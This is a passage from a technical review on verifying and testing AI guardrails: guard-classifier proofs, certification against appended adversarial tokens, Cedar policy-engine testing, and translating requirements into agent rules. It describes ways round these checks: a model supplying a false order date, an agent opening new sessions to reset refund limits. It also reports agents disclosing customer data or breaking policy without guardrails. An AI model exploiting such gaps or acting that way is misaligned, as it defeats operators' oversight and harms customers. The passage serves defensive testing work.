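The other obstacle is the size of modern guards. Most are transformers, networks whose many layers repeatedly mix information from all the words in a text. A verifier usually starts with a range of possible inputs and calculates a range for the result of each operation. These ranges include every possible result, but they are too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a program that treats the two x's separately gets a range from −1 to 1. The next layer starts from this range and widens it again.

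In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) measured the excess in single attention heads of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Attention heads are the units that mix information between words. When every word's representation could move by 1% of its length, a standard method typically overestimated a head's highest output by about twice the range over which that output actually varied. Ataei's method reduced the excess to about a tenth of the range, but it took a median of 22 seconds per case and handled only one head at a time, whereas GPT-2 has 144 heads in 12 layers.

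Proofs about whole transformers are still limited to small models. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tested models with up to six layers, varying the representation of one word. Its best method could prove robustness to changes up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could, but on one set of six-layer tests the average time rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that calculating ranges layer by layer failed even on a toy transformer with four layers. A second method succeeded, but it relied partly on testing because it estimated one of its error terms from 30 sampled points.

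### A proof about the last step

Kezins and colleagues avoided both obstacles by leaving most of the network out of the proof. In their guards, the transformer turns a prompt into a list x of d numbers, and a final step turns x into a harm score:

g = σ(z), where z = w·x + b and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The function σ, called a sigmoid, converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The proof concerns only this final step and works as follows:

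1. Run known harmful prompts through the transformer and record x for each.
2. Enclose these points in a box, tilted to fit them closely. (The tilted boxes come from *ANTONIO* (2023), an earlier tool for proofs about text classifiers.)
3. Find the lowest z in the box. Each coordinate adds to z separately, so the lowest total uses the bottom of a coordinate's range if its weight is positive and the top if its weight is negative.
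4. Convert this z into a score. The sigmoid only rises, so the lowest z gives the lowest score. If that score is above the threshold, the guard blocks every point in the box.

If coordinate i runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest value is

z_min = b + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ).

This formula finds the worst corner of a d-dimensional box exactly in about d steps, without checking all 2ᵈ corners. For a tilted box, the program rotates the weights as well, which leaves every score unchanged.

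For example, suppose that x has two coordinates, w = (2, −1), b = 0 and the threshold is 0.5. The guard blocks all four of these harmful prompts:

| Prompt | x₁ | x₂ | z = 2x₁ − x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| B | 2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| C | 2.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.94 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |

An upright box around the points runs from 1 to 3 on both axes. Its worst corner is (1, 3), where z is −1 and the score is 0.27, so the proof fails even though no known prompt is close to that corner. The points lie near a diagonal, so a tilted box fits them better. In that box, x₁ + x₂ runs from 2 to 6 and x₁ − x₂ from −0.4 to 0.4. The worst corner is now (0.8, 1.2), where z is 0.4 and the score is 0.60, so the proof succeeds.

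### Results for three guards

Kezins and colleagues trained their own versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B as guards, so the results don't directly apply to any commercial guard. They built the regions from 10,000 harmful texts in ToxiGen. Each guard had a balanced threshold and a strict one, both set using 200 test texts. The balanced threshold gave the best trade-off between missing harmful texts and flagging harmless ones. The strict threshold was just low enough to catch all 100 harmful texts in the test set.

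No guard passed at either threshold, whether the region was one large box or several smaller boxes around clusters of similar texts. The study reports only one verdict per set of smaller boxes, so some individual boxes may have passed.

Kezins and colleagues also tried a probabilistic version. They fitted one or more Gaussians (bell curves in many dimensions) to the same points and calculated what share of the fitted distribution scores above the threshold τ. For a single Gaussian in which z has mean μ and standard deviation s, the share is

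1 − Φ((σ⁻¹(τ) − μ)/s),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. The table compares these shares with the guards' results on the test texts. The numbers of harmless texts blocked follow from the study's precision figures.

| Guard and threshold | Harmful texts blocked, of 100 | Harmless texts blocked, of 100 | Share of fitted distribution above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
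| BERT, balanced (0.48) | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT, strict (0.13) | 100 | 59 | 100% |
| GPT-2, balanced (0.37) | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2, strict (0.15) | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama, both (0.80) | 100 | 3 | 80% |

Kezins and colleagues conclude that coverage is stable for GPT-2 and Llama and volatile for BERT. But Llama's two thresholds are the same, so its coverage couldn't have changed. BERT's perfect coverage at the strict threshold is also less impressive because the guard then blocks more than half of the harmless texts.

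The shares are exact for the fitted curves but don't closely match the guards' test results. BERT blocked 86% of the harmful test texts, compared with a share of 55%, and Llama blocked all of them, compared with a share of 80%. Either the curves fit poorly or the 100 test texts were easier than the full 10,000. Counting how many of the 10,000 each guard blocked would help to settle this, but the paper gives only the lowest scores.

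### What the proof added to an ordinary test

The lowest scores among the 10,000 harmful texts were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all far below even the strict thresholds. A region can't pass if it contains a prompt the guard misses, so an ordinary labelled test was enough to predict the result for the single large boxes, which enclosed all 10,000 texts. The labelled test also produced readable failures, including an undisguised list of insults about women.

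Kezins and colleagues reasonably present these low scores as confirmation that the failed proofs reflect real mistakes. They also argue that red-teaming can't substitute for verification, but here running the guards on known prompts revealed the same weakness.

The proof adds nothing to a labelled test if the region is the smallest convex one (without dents or holes) that contains the known prompts. This region contains only the known points and weighted averages of them. The z of a weighted average is the same weighted average of the known z values, so it can't be below the lowest of them. If the guard blocks every known prompt, it therefore blocks the whole region. A box is larger, and the proof adds information only about the extra space, which contains none of the known prompts.

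A guard that blocks everything would also pass this proof. GPT-2 would pass only with a threshold below 0.002, and even at 0.15 it blocked 83 of the 100 harmless texts. A guard shouldn't pass on every region, because some regions contain harmless texts that it would have to block. When Kezins and colleagues built GPT-2's box from 9,900 harmful texts and checked it on the 200 test texts, its precision was only 56%, so it also enclosed many harmless ones.

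### Harmful prompts outside the region

In the two-dimensional example, a new harmful prompt at (1, 2.5) would score 0.38 and get past the classifier. The proof for the tilted box remains valid because the prompt lies outside it. The prompt does fall inside the upright box, for which the proof failed. A tighter region is easier to verify partly because it leaves out prompts like this one.

In the same check, GPT-2's box contained 83% of the new harmful texts and Llama's only 23%. Dividing Llama's region into smaller boxes raised Llama's share to 28% at best, so even a successful proof for Llama would have left out most new texts from the same collection. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that the proof also wouldn't cover kinds of harm missing from the collection, such as privacy violations.

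They think Llama's figure is low because larger models spread their representations of harm over a wide area instead of grouping them in compact clusters. They also mention the number of dimensions as a difficulty, and it may explain much of the gap. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that above about 100 dimensions, new data almost never fall inside the smallest convex region containing the earlier data.

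Boxes are roomier, but a new point still has to fall within the range on every axis. On one axis, a new point drawn from the same distribution as 9,900 earlier ones falls outside their range with probability 2/9,901. If the axes are independent, it falls inside on all of them with probability (1 − 2/9,901)ᵈ. That is 86% for d = 768, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and 44% for d = 4,096, the size of Llama-3.1-8B. So a large difference would appear even if both models represented harm equally compactly. Tilting the box to fit the 9,900 points probably lowers both percentages further, especially in 4,096 dimensions. Repeating the test after reducing Llama's points to 768 dimensions would help show whether the difference comes from the number of dimensions or from how compactly each model represents harm.

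### Points that match no prompt

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) explains that prompts can produce only a countable set of internal states, because all possible prompts could in principle be listed one after another. A box contains uncountably many points, so nearly all of them match no prompt. A failed proof may therefore identify a weakness that nobody could trigger, like the empty corner at (1, 3).

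Prompts can be recovered from a language model's internal states, so Kezins and colleagues' claim that it is "fundamentally impossible" to turn a failing point back into a prompt is too strong for points that come from prompts. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts give a transformer language model different internal states, and presents an algorithm that recovers the exact text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same task for GPT-2 using the final-layer states at every position in the text, whereas a guard's score depends on the state at only one position. The worst corner of a box, however, almost certainly doesn't come from any prompt, so there is no text to recover.

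Unlike a proof about a guard classifier, a generated test that fails gives developers a text they can read and an attacker could send. But a million passes don't rule out a failure on the next input. Proofs about policy engines avoid the problem of points that correspond to no text, because the engines' rules and requests are already exact.

### A guarantee about text

Guarantees about actual prompts are possible if the kind of change is narrow enough. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes a method called erase-and-check. To guard against an attacker who adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt, it runs a safety filter on the full text, then on the text without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. One version is the original harmful prompt, so if the filter flags that, the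 method blocks the altered prompt whatever the attacker added.

The guarantee therefore depends on how many plain harmful prompts the filter catches, and developers still have to measure that with a labelled test. If a deterministic filter catches 95 of 100 such prompts, erase-and-check catches at least those 95 after any addition within the limit. In this example, erase-and-check needs 21 checks per prompt, and each check could raise a false alarm. It also does not protect against rewording.

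## Random testing of the Cedar policy engine

A policy engine is easier to test thoroughly than a guard model because its rules are exact, so a person can work out the right decision for any request. Cedar, AWS's permissions language, is an unusually well documented example. Its developers combined proofs with random tests and published the bugs they found and those they missed.

### How Cedar reaches a decision

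A Cedar rule either permits or forbids something. It specifies who is acting, what they want to do and what they want to do it to, and it may add further conditions. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, illustrate the language with TinyTodo, an imaginary application for to-do lists. Two of its rules are:

- Permit: any user may create a list or see which lists they own.
- Forbid: members of the team "interns" may not create a list.

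Suppose these are the only rules and an intern called Aaron makes three requests. A forbid rule overrides a permit rule, and the engine denies any request that no rule permits.

| Aaron's request | Permit rule applies | Forbid rule applies | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a list | Yes | Yes | Deny |
| See his own lists | Yes | No | Allow |
| Read a colleague's list | No | No | Deny |

Cedar has no general loops and its rules can't change any data, so every decision ends and the order of the rules doesn't matter.

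### Cedar and AI agents

AWS designed Cedar for ordinary applications but now also uses it to control agents. In AgentCore, each tool is an action, and rules can refer to the arguments of a tool call, such as the amount of a refund. According to AWS, Cedar has three other uses there besides deciding individual calls. When a person writes a rule or a language model drafts one from plain English, Cedar checks that the tools and arguments in it exist. When an administrator attaches a set of rules to a gateway, an analysis program checks the rules for conflicts. When an agent requests a list of its tools, the gateway leaves out any tool that the rules would always deny.

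Since June 2026, gateway rules can also use the results of Bedrock's classifiers (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). Proofs about the engine can't show whether a classifier's score is right.

Other companies use Cedar in a similar way. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpoint between agents and business software that the data company Redpanda built. The researchers ran 3,621 trials with four language models and simulated versions of two business systems. In the main comparison, the share of trials in which an agent received protected data, revealed it or made a forbidden change fell from 57.6% without the checkpoint to 0.2% with it. Agents also completed fewer of their tasks with the checkpoint (60.9%) than without it (79.1%). These differences can't be attributed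 to Cedar alone, because the checkpoint also removes protected data from tool replies.

### One language, two implementations

Disselkoen and colleagues wrote the core of Cedar twice. They wrote a model in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and the production engine in Rust, a language suited to fast software. The Lean model has about 1,700 lines, compared with 15,700 for the Rust code, and is simple enough for people to read as a specification.

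The team proved properties of the Lean model, then used differential testing to compare the model with the Rust code on millions of random inputs. They wrote property-based tests for Rust code that has no counterpart in Lean, such as the parser, which reads the text of a rule.

The proofs therefore apply to the model, and only tests connect the model to the production engine. The team considered two ways to avoid this gap. One was to use the Lean version in production, but Lean had few libraries and few experienced programmers, and debugging it might have meant reading machine-generated C code. The other was to prove the properties of the Rust code directly, but in 2024 the tools for this couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library.

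The team proved seven properties. Three of them have already come up: a forbid rule overrides any permit rule, the engine denies by default, and the order of the rules makes no difference. The other four are:

- Explicit allow: if the engine allows a request, some permit rule applied.
- Sound slicing: to save time, the engine evaluates only the rules relevant to a request, and this gives the same decision as evaluating them all.
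- Validation soundness: if the validator accepts a rule, evaluating it never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with a name. The request and data must fit the application's schema, a description of its users, resources, actions and data.
- Termination: Cedar's functions always finish.

The seven properties guarantee less than they seem to. Denial by default and explicit allow are logically equivalent, because the engine can only allow or deny a request. An engine that denies every request would also satisfy all seven properties. The Lean code rules out such an engine, because a few lines of it define exactly when to allow a request. A reader can check those lines against the intended meaning, and differential testing then compares the Rust engine with them.

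Validation soundness was by far the hardest property to prove. About 4,700 of the 5,700 lines of proof concern the validator, whose model is only about 530 lines long.

### Generating useful inputs

Each test needs rules, data about users and resources, and a request. If a generator produces these independently, most rules will make no sense for the data. A rule might compare a name with a number or refer to a property that no record has. The engine skips any rule it can't evaluate and denies the request if no working permit rule remains. The Lean model does the same, so the two versions agree, but the test has exercised only error handling. If a rule refers to three properties and each has a 1% chance of existing in the random data, only one test in a million gets past error handling.

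Cedar's main generator avoids the problem by inventing the schema first:

1. It generates a schema in which, for instance, each order has a whole number called "quantity".
2. It generates records that fit the schema.
3. It generates rules and requests that use the schema's names and types.

In the third step, the generator works backwards from the type of value it needs. A condition has to be true or false, so the generator might choose "is less than", which produces such a value from two numbers. For those numbers, it might choose the order's quantity and 50. This is called type-directed generation because the required types guide every choice. Pałka and others had already used the idea to test a compiler.

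A type-directed generator that makes only sensible rules never tests error handling, so Disselkoen and colleagues built another that uses real names from the schema but may combine them wrongly. They hoped that code-coverage feedback from their fuzzing tool would lead the looser generator to sensible rules as well and let them drop the type-directed one, but it didn't. The type-directed generator produced more complex conditions and found bugs faster, and they kept both.

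Even the type-directed generator wasted many tests. In a typical run, 35.5% of its conditions were just "true" or "false", much like Claessen and Hughes's insertions into empty lists. Code coverage hadn't revealed this, since a generator can reach every line of a program with trivial inputs. The team added a generator that builds expressions of every type, not only true-or-false conditions, and 9.7% of its true-or-false expressions were trivial.

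### The bugs

The tests found 21 bugs.

| What the test checks | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The Rust and Lean engines make the same decision | 6 |
| The Rust and Lean validators agree about a rule | 4 |
| Writing a rule out as text and parsing it gives the same rule | 6 |
| The same, with automatic formatting before parsing | 2 |
| A rule that the validator accepts causes no type errors | 3 |
| Random bytes don't crash the parser | 0 |

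Differential testing found the ten in the first two rows, and property-based testing found the other eleven.

Four of the six disagreements between the engines concerned internet addresses, which a rule can use to restrict access to a company's own network. For example, the Rust engine accepted addresses containing octal (base 8) numbers and the Lean model did not. This could matter because "010" means 8 in octal but looks like 10, so two programs may read the same address differently. In another case, the Lean model, which serves as the specification, wrongly rejected a valid address. None of the six disagreements concerned the way Cedar combines permit and forbid rules, and a separate test that used several rules without conditions found no disagreements either.

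One disagreement led the team to change the language. An early, unreleased version of Cedar had a function that returned the length of a piece of text, and the two implementations counted differently. The word "café", for instance, has four visible characters but usually takes up five bytes, because computers usually store "é" as two bytes. Some programs store the "e" and its accent as separate characters, which makes five characters and six bytes. A rule that permits names with a length of at most four could therefore accept or reject "café", depending on the method of counting. The team could have made one implementation match the other, but they decided that the function would confuse users and removed it.

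Disselkoen and colleagues found four more bugs, all in the validator, while writing proofs. Lean requires a proof that every function finishes, and trying to write one for the validator revealed that it ran forever on some inputs. They found the other three bugs while proving validation soundness. Random tests of that property had found three other bugs before the proof was complete, so testing a property first can save time on the proof.

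### Bugs that the tests missed

The team runs each test for six hours a day on four virtual processors, which is usually enough for millions of inputs. The six-hour limit is arbitrary, but by the end of a run the tests reach little or no new code. The team also saves a small selection of the generated inputs and runs them on every code change. These saved inputs have caught several bugs in new features before the next daily run.

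Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed. In three cases, the generators could have produced an input that triggered the bug but didn't. One of these was the bug that made the validator run forever. Another was a mistake in the Rust version of "in", the operator that checks whether someone belongs to a group. The TinyTodo rule about interns depends on that operator, so this bug could have been more serious than any of the six disagreements the tests found.

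Three of the other missed bugs were in functions that no test called. The last three involved malformed rules or schemas. One of these was a parser crash, although the test that feeds random bytes to the parser had found nothing. Random bytes almost never resemble a rule, as McKeeman had found with compilers, and the structured generators produced only grammatically correct rules, so neither kind of test was likely to produce a rule that was almost correct. In 2024, the team was looking into producing such rules by making small changes to valid ones.

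### Proofs about the generator

Good generators take a lot of work to write and maintain. Ng and colleagues report that Cedar's developers needed about six months to write a working draft of their generator, which was about 5,400 lines long. The developers then changed it in 39 of the next 41 months, partly to keep up with the language and partly because the random inputs were often too large.

Earlier tools could prove that a generator is sound, meaning that everything it produces is valid, and complete, meaning that it can produce every valid input. Neither property guarantees useful tests. Ng and colleagues give the example of a generator that produces trees of numbers. Half the time it returns an empty tree. Otherwise it creates a branching point and calls itself twice, once for each branch. This generator is sound and complete, but half of its trees are empty. It also has no finite average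 running time. If C is the average number of calls needed for one tree, then

C = 1 + ½ × 2C = 1 + C,

which no finite number satisfies. The generator stops with probability 1, but occasionally it produces a tree so large that it dominates the whole test run. Cedar's conditions can contain other conditions, so a careless generator for them could have the same fault.

Ng and colleagues proved both faults with their library, Basalt. For Cedar, they used a language model, Claude Opus 5.0, to restate the validator as 159 logical relations and to prove that these match the original. A program called Specimen then derived a new generator from the relations and proved it sound and complete. They proved three further results, again with a language model writing the proofs, and each corresponds to something that Cedar's developers had repeatedly adjusted by hand:

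- Schemas: the validator checks a rule once for every allowed combination of user type, action and resource type. The number of combinations never exceeds a chosen limit, and at least 27% of schemas have more than one, provided that the generator's settings allow it.
- Groups: Cedar's data can place groups inside other groups. In one mode, the average number of group types above any given type grows at most logarithmically with a size setting, so doubling the setting adds no more than a fixed amount.
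- Conditions: the depth to which conditions can nest has an upper limit that depends on the generator's size settings and on the schema.

The 27% result is useful because a bug in handling several combinations can't appear in a schema with only one. The probability that none of ten independent schemas has more than one combination is at most 0.73¹⁰, or about 4%.

Ng and colleagues report no new bugs in Cedar, and they didn't test whether the new Cedar generator finds more bugs than the handwritten one. The proofs show that the inputs have the variety and size the developers wanted, but such inputs may or may not expose the remaining bugs. The team found 37 bugs in Strata, a language for proving facts about programs, using other generators they had built in Basalt. Nine were mistakes in specifications, some of which they discovered while proving the generators correct.

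### Correct engine, wrong rule

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats expressing a user's authorization correctly and preserving it during execution as separate obligations. Tests of Cedar's engine cover only execution, and an engine with no bugs will still enforce a mistaken rule.

In AWS's documentation, *Understanding Cedar policies* limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule meant to enforce this limit permits only amounts below $500, so the engine denies a refund of exactly $500. Differential testing can't find this mistake, because the Lean model and the Rust engine both apply the rule as written.

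That fault only blocks a legitimate refund, but others can let through a call that should be blocked. In AWS's example of a rule against refunds on orders more than 90 days old, the language model supplies the order date as an argument of the tool call, so the rule works only if the model gives the true date. If it gives yesterday's date for a 100-day-old order, the engine applies the rule correctly and allows the refund, and the shop loses money unless the refund tool checks the date itself. A limit on the refund amount works even if the model is confused or an attacker has manipulated it, because the tool pays the amount in the call. A safer date rule would use the shop's records, as AWS's bulk-discount rule takes the customer's status from a login token that the model can't alter.

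### Comparing two sets of rules

Cedar's developers also built a tool that can find some policy faults without running any tests. It translates rules into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. To compare rule sets A and B, the solver looks for a request r and data d such that

A allows r with data d, and B does not, or the reverse.

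If the solver finds such a case, the tool displays it as a counterexample. If it proves that there is none, the two sets allow exactly the same requests. Unlike a random test, this covers every possible request, including those that a generator would almost never produce. Suppose A permits refunds below $500 and B permits refunds of $500 or less. They differ only at 500. A generator that chose evenly among all the 64-bit whole numbers that Cedar can represent would pick 500 about once in 18 quintillion attempts, but the solver can work it out from the two conditions. (A tester who thought of trying values next to each limit would find it quickly too.)

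Cutler and colleagues show how the comparison can catch a mistake made while simplifying rules. Somebody replaces TinyTodo's two rules about creating lists, a permit rule and a forbid rule, with one permit rule that excludes interns. The original permit rule covered both creating lists and seeing one's own, but the forbid rule applied only to creating them, so the new rule also stops interns from seeing their own lists. The solver finds that Aaron could see his lists under the old rules and can't under the new one. Limiting the exception to the creation of lists fixes the mistake.

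A solver could also raise false alarms based on impossible data, such as two teams that each belong to the other. Cedar's translation adds conditions that exclude such cases, but only for the users, teams and resources that the rules refer to, because a general condition covering all possible data could leave the solver without an answer. In the 2024 evaluation, translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average. By then, the developers had proved on paper that the translation gives neither false alarms nor false assurances, and they were working on a version of the proof that Lean could check.

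For the edited bulk-discount rule that looked stricter but wasn't, the tool reports that the new rules are more permissive for discounts and equivalent for refunds. It can't show whether the shop wanted the change. It also needs a second set of rules for comparison, and if the old and new rules contain the same mistake, it reports that they are equivalent. AWS uses the same technique to check single sets of rules for conditions that can never be true, conditions that are always true, and permit rules that a forbid rule cancels completely. None of these checks would flag the $500 rule, which is an ordinary rule that doesn't match the requirement. Millstone and colleagues point out that such analysis doesn't cover what the organisation intended.

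Standard Cedar also evaluates each request separately, so under a $500 limit an agent can make ten refunds of $499. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes an extension called Dogwood, whose rules can depend on what the agent has already done, for example by limiting the total amount of its refunds. The proofs about Cedar don't cover these new conditions. AWS has published a Dogwood interpreter, but InfoQ (2026) reports that it is meant for exploration and testing, not production use. AgentCore runs Dogwood rules as a service, but it counts actions only within one session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, so an agent that can start a new session can restart the count.

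## Written requirements turned into agent rules and tests

A company's requirements for its AI agent usually start as sentences, such as "give a refund only after verifying the customer's identity". Someone has to turn this sentence into a rule about tool calls to enforce it, and into test cases with expected outcomes to test the guardrail. Language models now do some of this work. Either translation can be wrong, and if both contain the same mistake, the tests will still pass.

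### A rule about order

The refund requirement concerns a sequence of calls, because the same refund is acceptable after an identity check and forbidden before one. Write the agent's calls in order as c₁, …, cₙ. The property is:

if the guardrail allows cᵢ, and cᵢ refunds an order belonging to customer k, then for some j < i, cⱼ was a successful check of k's identity.

Suppose there are two customers, Ann and Ben, and four possible calls: check Ann, check Ben, refund Ann and refund Ben. Every check succeeds. The guardrail under test sets a flag when any identity check succeeds and allows every refund while the flag is set.

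Testing each call alone in a new session does not reveal the fault, because the guardrail correctly allows both checks and denies both refunds. Two of the 16 two-call sequences reveal it: check Ann then refund Ben, and check Ben then refund Ann. Of the 64 three-call sequences, 16 contain a wrong decision. If a generator first finds the fault in a session of 20 calls, shrinking can reduce that session to two calls.

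A developer might repair the guardrail by storing the name of the last customer checked. The table compares the two versions.

| Sequence | Has the agent checked this customer? | One flag | Last customer checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund Ann | No | Deny | Deny |
| Check Ann, refund Ann | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| Check Ann, refund Ben | No | Allow | Deny |
| Check Ann, check Ben, refund Ann | Yes | Allow | Deny |

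The repaired version satisfies the property, but in the last row it denies a refund to a customer whose identity the agent has checked. The test has revealed a case that the written requirement doesn't settle, so the denial may or may not be a fault. "Only after" specifies when a refund is forbidden, not when the guardrail must allow it, and a shop might want each new check to end the previous customer's session.

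Trying every sequence of calls soon becomes impractical. An agent with 14 tools has about 540,000 sequences of five calls, before a tester varies the arguments. *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (2025) describes a generator that tracks the state after each call so that it produces only sequences that can run. It then samples them for variety. A guardrail test also needs sequences that run but break the policy.

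*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains a similar rule for a retail agent. The agent can fetch an order's details only if it has successfully looked up the customer by email, the order exists, and the customer owns it. The one-flag guardrail doesn't check ownership. In one of the paper's tests, an agent supervised by a guard model fetched and disclosed a customer's order without any lookup.

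### How many requirements can become rules

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied the limits of such rules. They call a guardrail symbolic if it decides by explicit rules in code rather than with a trained model. They first reviewed 80 AI agent safety and security benchmarks. Of these, 49 (61%) gave the agent no safety policy, and 19 (24%) gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only seven (9%) stated rules concrete enough to check, and the other five were unclear.

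Without a written rule, a benchmark's expected answers can contradict each other. In one benchmark, Hong and colleagues found a task that requires an agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead is qualified, and another that requires it to answer an almost identical question, so no single rule could satisfy both.

They then examined three policies sentence by sentence. The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so they used language models to write one.

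| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by explicit rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings (τ²-Bench) | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car assistant (CAR-bench) | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records (MedAgentBench) | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple checks are enough for 88 of the 93, and the other five need rules about the order of calls or where information flows. This count may understate the importance of order. One of the simple checks compares the customer's ID with the ticket owner's before cancelling a ticket, but the model supplies the customer's ID and could give a false one, as with the order date in AWS's refund rule. A safer rule would take the ID from an earlier identity check, so it would depend on the order of calls. Sometimes a design change removes the need for such a rule. For example, if the cancellation tool itself asks the user to confirm, no rule has to check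 the earlier calls for a confirmation.

### Violations and task success

Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without the symbolic guardrails. All the agents had the full policy in their instructions.

| Test | Model | Runs with a violation, no guardrail | Task success, no guardrail | Task success, with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
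| In-car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Without the guardrails, 62% of runs on 50 medical tasks designed to provoke violations contained one. With them, Hong and colleagues found no violations in any test. This result was guaranteed because the same rules define violations and block them. It doesn't show that the rules match the written requirements, and it excludes every requirement that the researchers could not turn into a rule.

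The measured gains in task success are statistically significant on the in-car and medical tests but not on the 50 airline tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent reads the error message, learns which rule it broke and tries a permitted alternative. Kamath and colleagues report similar gains on customer-service tasks, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

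A guardrail that only blocks calls can't fix every failure. It can stop a refund that comes too early, but it can't make the agent send a receipt afterwards. In *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), leaving out a required call accounted for 52–57% of the stronger models' failures. The guardrails in that study could also alert the agent to what it had missed, and they recovered about a fifth of failures.

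### When a model writes the rules

Hong's team wrote its rules by hand. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to extract rules from the airline and retail policies of τ²-Bench, then used a program to look for rules that couldn't work. It found such defects in 37% of the 79 candidate airline rules and 13% of the 53 candidate retail rules.

In one case, the model turned a requirement to authenticate the user first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so the agent could never call any tool. This rule would pass any test of the refund property because it never allows a refund. To catch it, a tester needs a second property, that some sequence of allowed calls ends in a refund. The program in *NOMOS* repairs this fault in single rules, but Yu and colleagues note that two rules can each pass the program's check and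 still block each other. Testing with generated call sequences could find such deadlocks.

Another rule was workable but reversed the policy it came from. A phone company's policy required checking that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the model produced a rule against requesting payment while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by applying the rule to recorded sessions in which an agent without guardrails had completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. These sessions work much like a control set, although an agent can break a rule and still complete its task.

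With the repaired rules, the share of the airline agent's state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116), while the number of compliant calls fell only slightly, from 119 to 113. In a test with an office-messaging agent, however, repairing an ineffective rule cut the number of attacks that succeeded through a tool call from 15 of 105 to none, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 57% to 14%.

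In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a language model to translate the medical policy from Hong's study into Cedar. When they applied the Cedar rules to recorded runs of the ordinary medical tasks, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. They interpret this as wider coverage of the policy, since Hong's team had coded only 23 of its rules. But a rule that blocks every change would produce almost the same figures, and Mondl and colleagues didn't measure task success. The two rules that fired most often, one about restating the patient's identity and one about confirmation, each fired 416 times, which suggests they were blocking the same calls. Both rules depend on what happened earlier in the session, and the paper leaves rules about the order of actions to future work.

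### Microsoft's ASSERT and ACS

Microsoft released two open-source tools in June 2026 for turning written requirements into tests and agent rules. ASSERT (Adaptive Spec-driven Scoring for Evaluation and Regression Testing) generates the tests, and ACS (Agent Control Specification) applies the rules while the agent runs. According to Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*, a language model first expands the requirement into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which people can edit. ASSERT then generates conversations for each behaviour, runs the agent and records its tool calls. A language model judges each recording and cites the behaviour and the action that led to its verdict.

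Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* applies ASSERT and ACS to a demonstration agent for bank support. The agent was required to have verified authorization before reading or changing sensitive customers' data. It already had a correct check for deposit accounts, but the services for loans, brokerage and client records were added later and never used it. ASSERT generated requests for all four services and exposed the gap. On 72 prompts, the agent broke the requirement in 8% of cases with its original safeguards, 6% with a stronger written instruction and 0% with an ACS rule. It refused no legitimate requests in any of the three conditions.

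The difference between 8% and 6% is only one or two prompts if the percentages refer to all 72. It could also be a judging error, since Microsoft's model judges agreed with people 80–90% of the time in its validation. In a separate Microsoft study of five kinds of behaviour, ASSERT's tests covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour as those of an in-house alternative. Microsoft doesn't give the counts behind these figures, and it warns that the bank results come from synthetic cases and don't show how often such failures occur in real use.

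Microsoft says that the rule extended to new services without new code, but this depends on how those services label their data. The published extract treats a record with no risk label as "standard", so the rule would miss a new service that omitted the label, much as the old check missed the loan service. The extract also does not check for verification. It withholds every sensitive record and directs the agent to a separate review portal, which is stricter than the requirement.

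Microsoft gives no measurements for most of its claims about ACS. ACS can evaluate a policy at eight points, including before and after each tool call. Microsoft promises that the same rules will work in different agent frameworks and that ACS will block an action if a check fails to run. ACS doesn't store the session's history, so the application has to supply any earlier calls and approvals a rule needs. If an application left the identity checks out of that history, a correct refund rule would still give wrong results. A generator could test for this by running whole sessions through the application instead of sending prepared histories to the rule.

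### Requirements that need judgement

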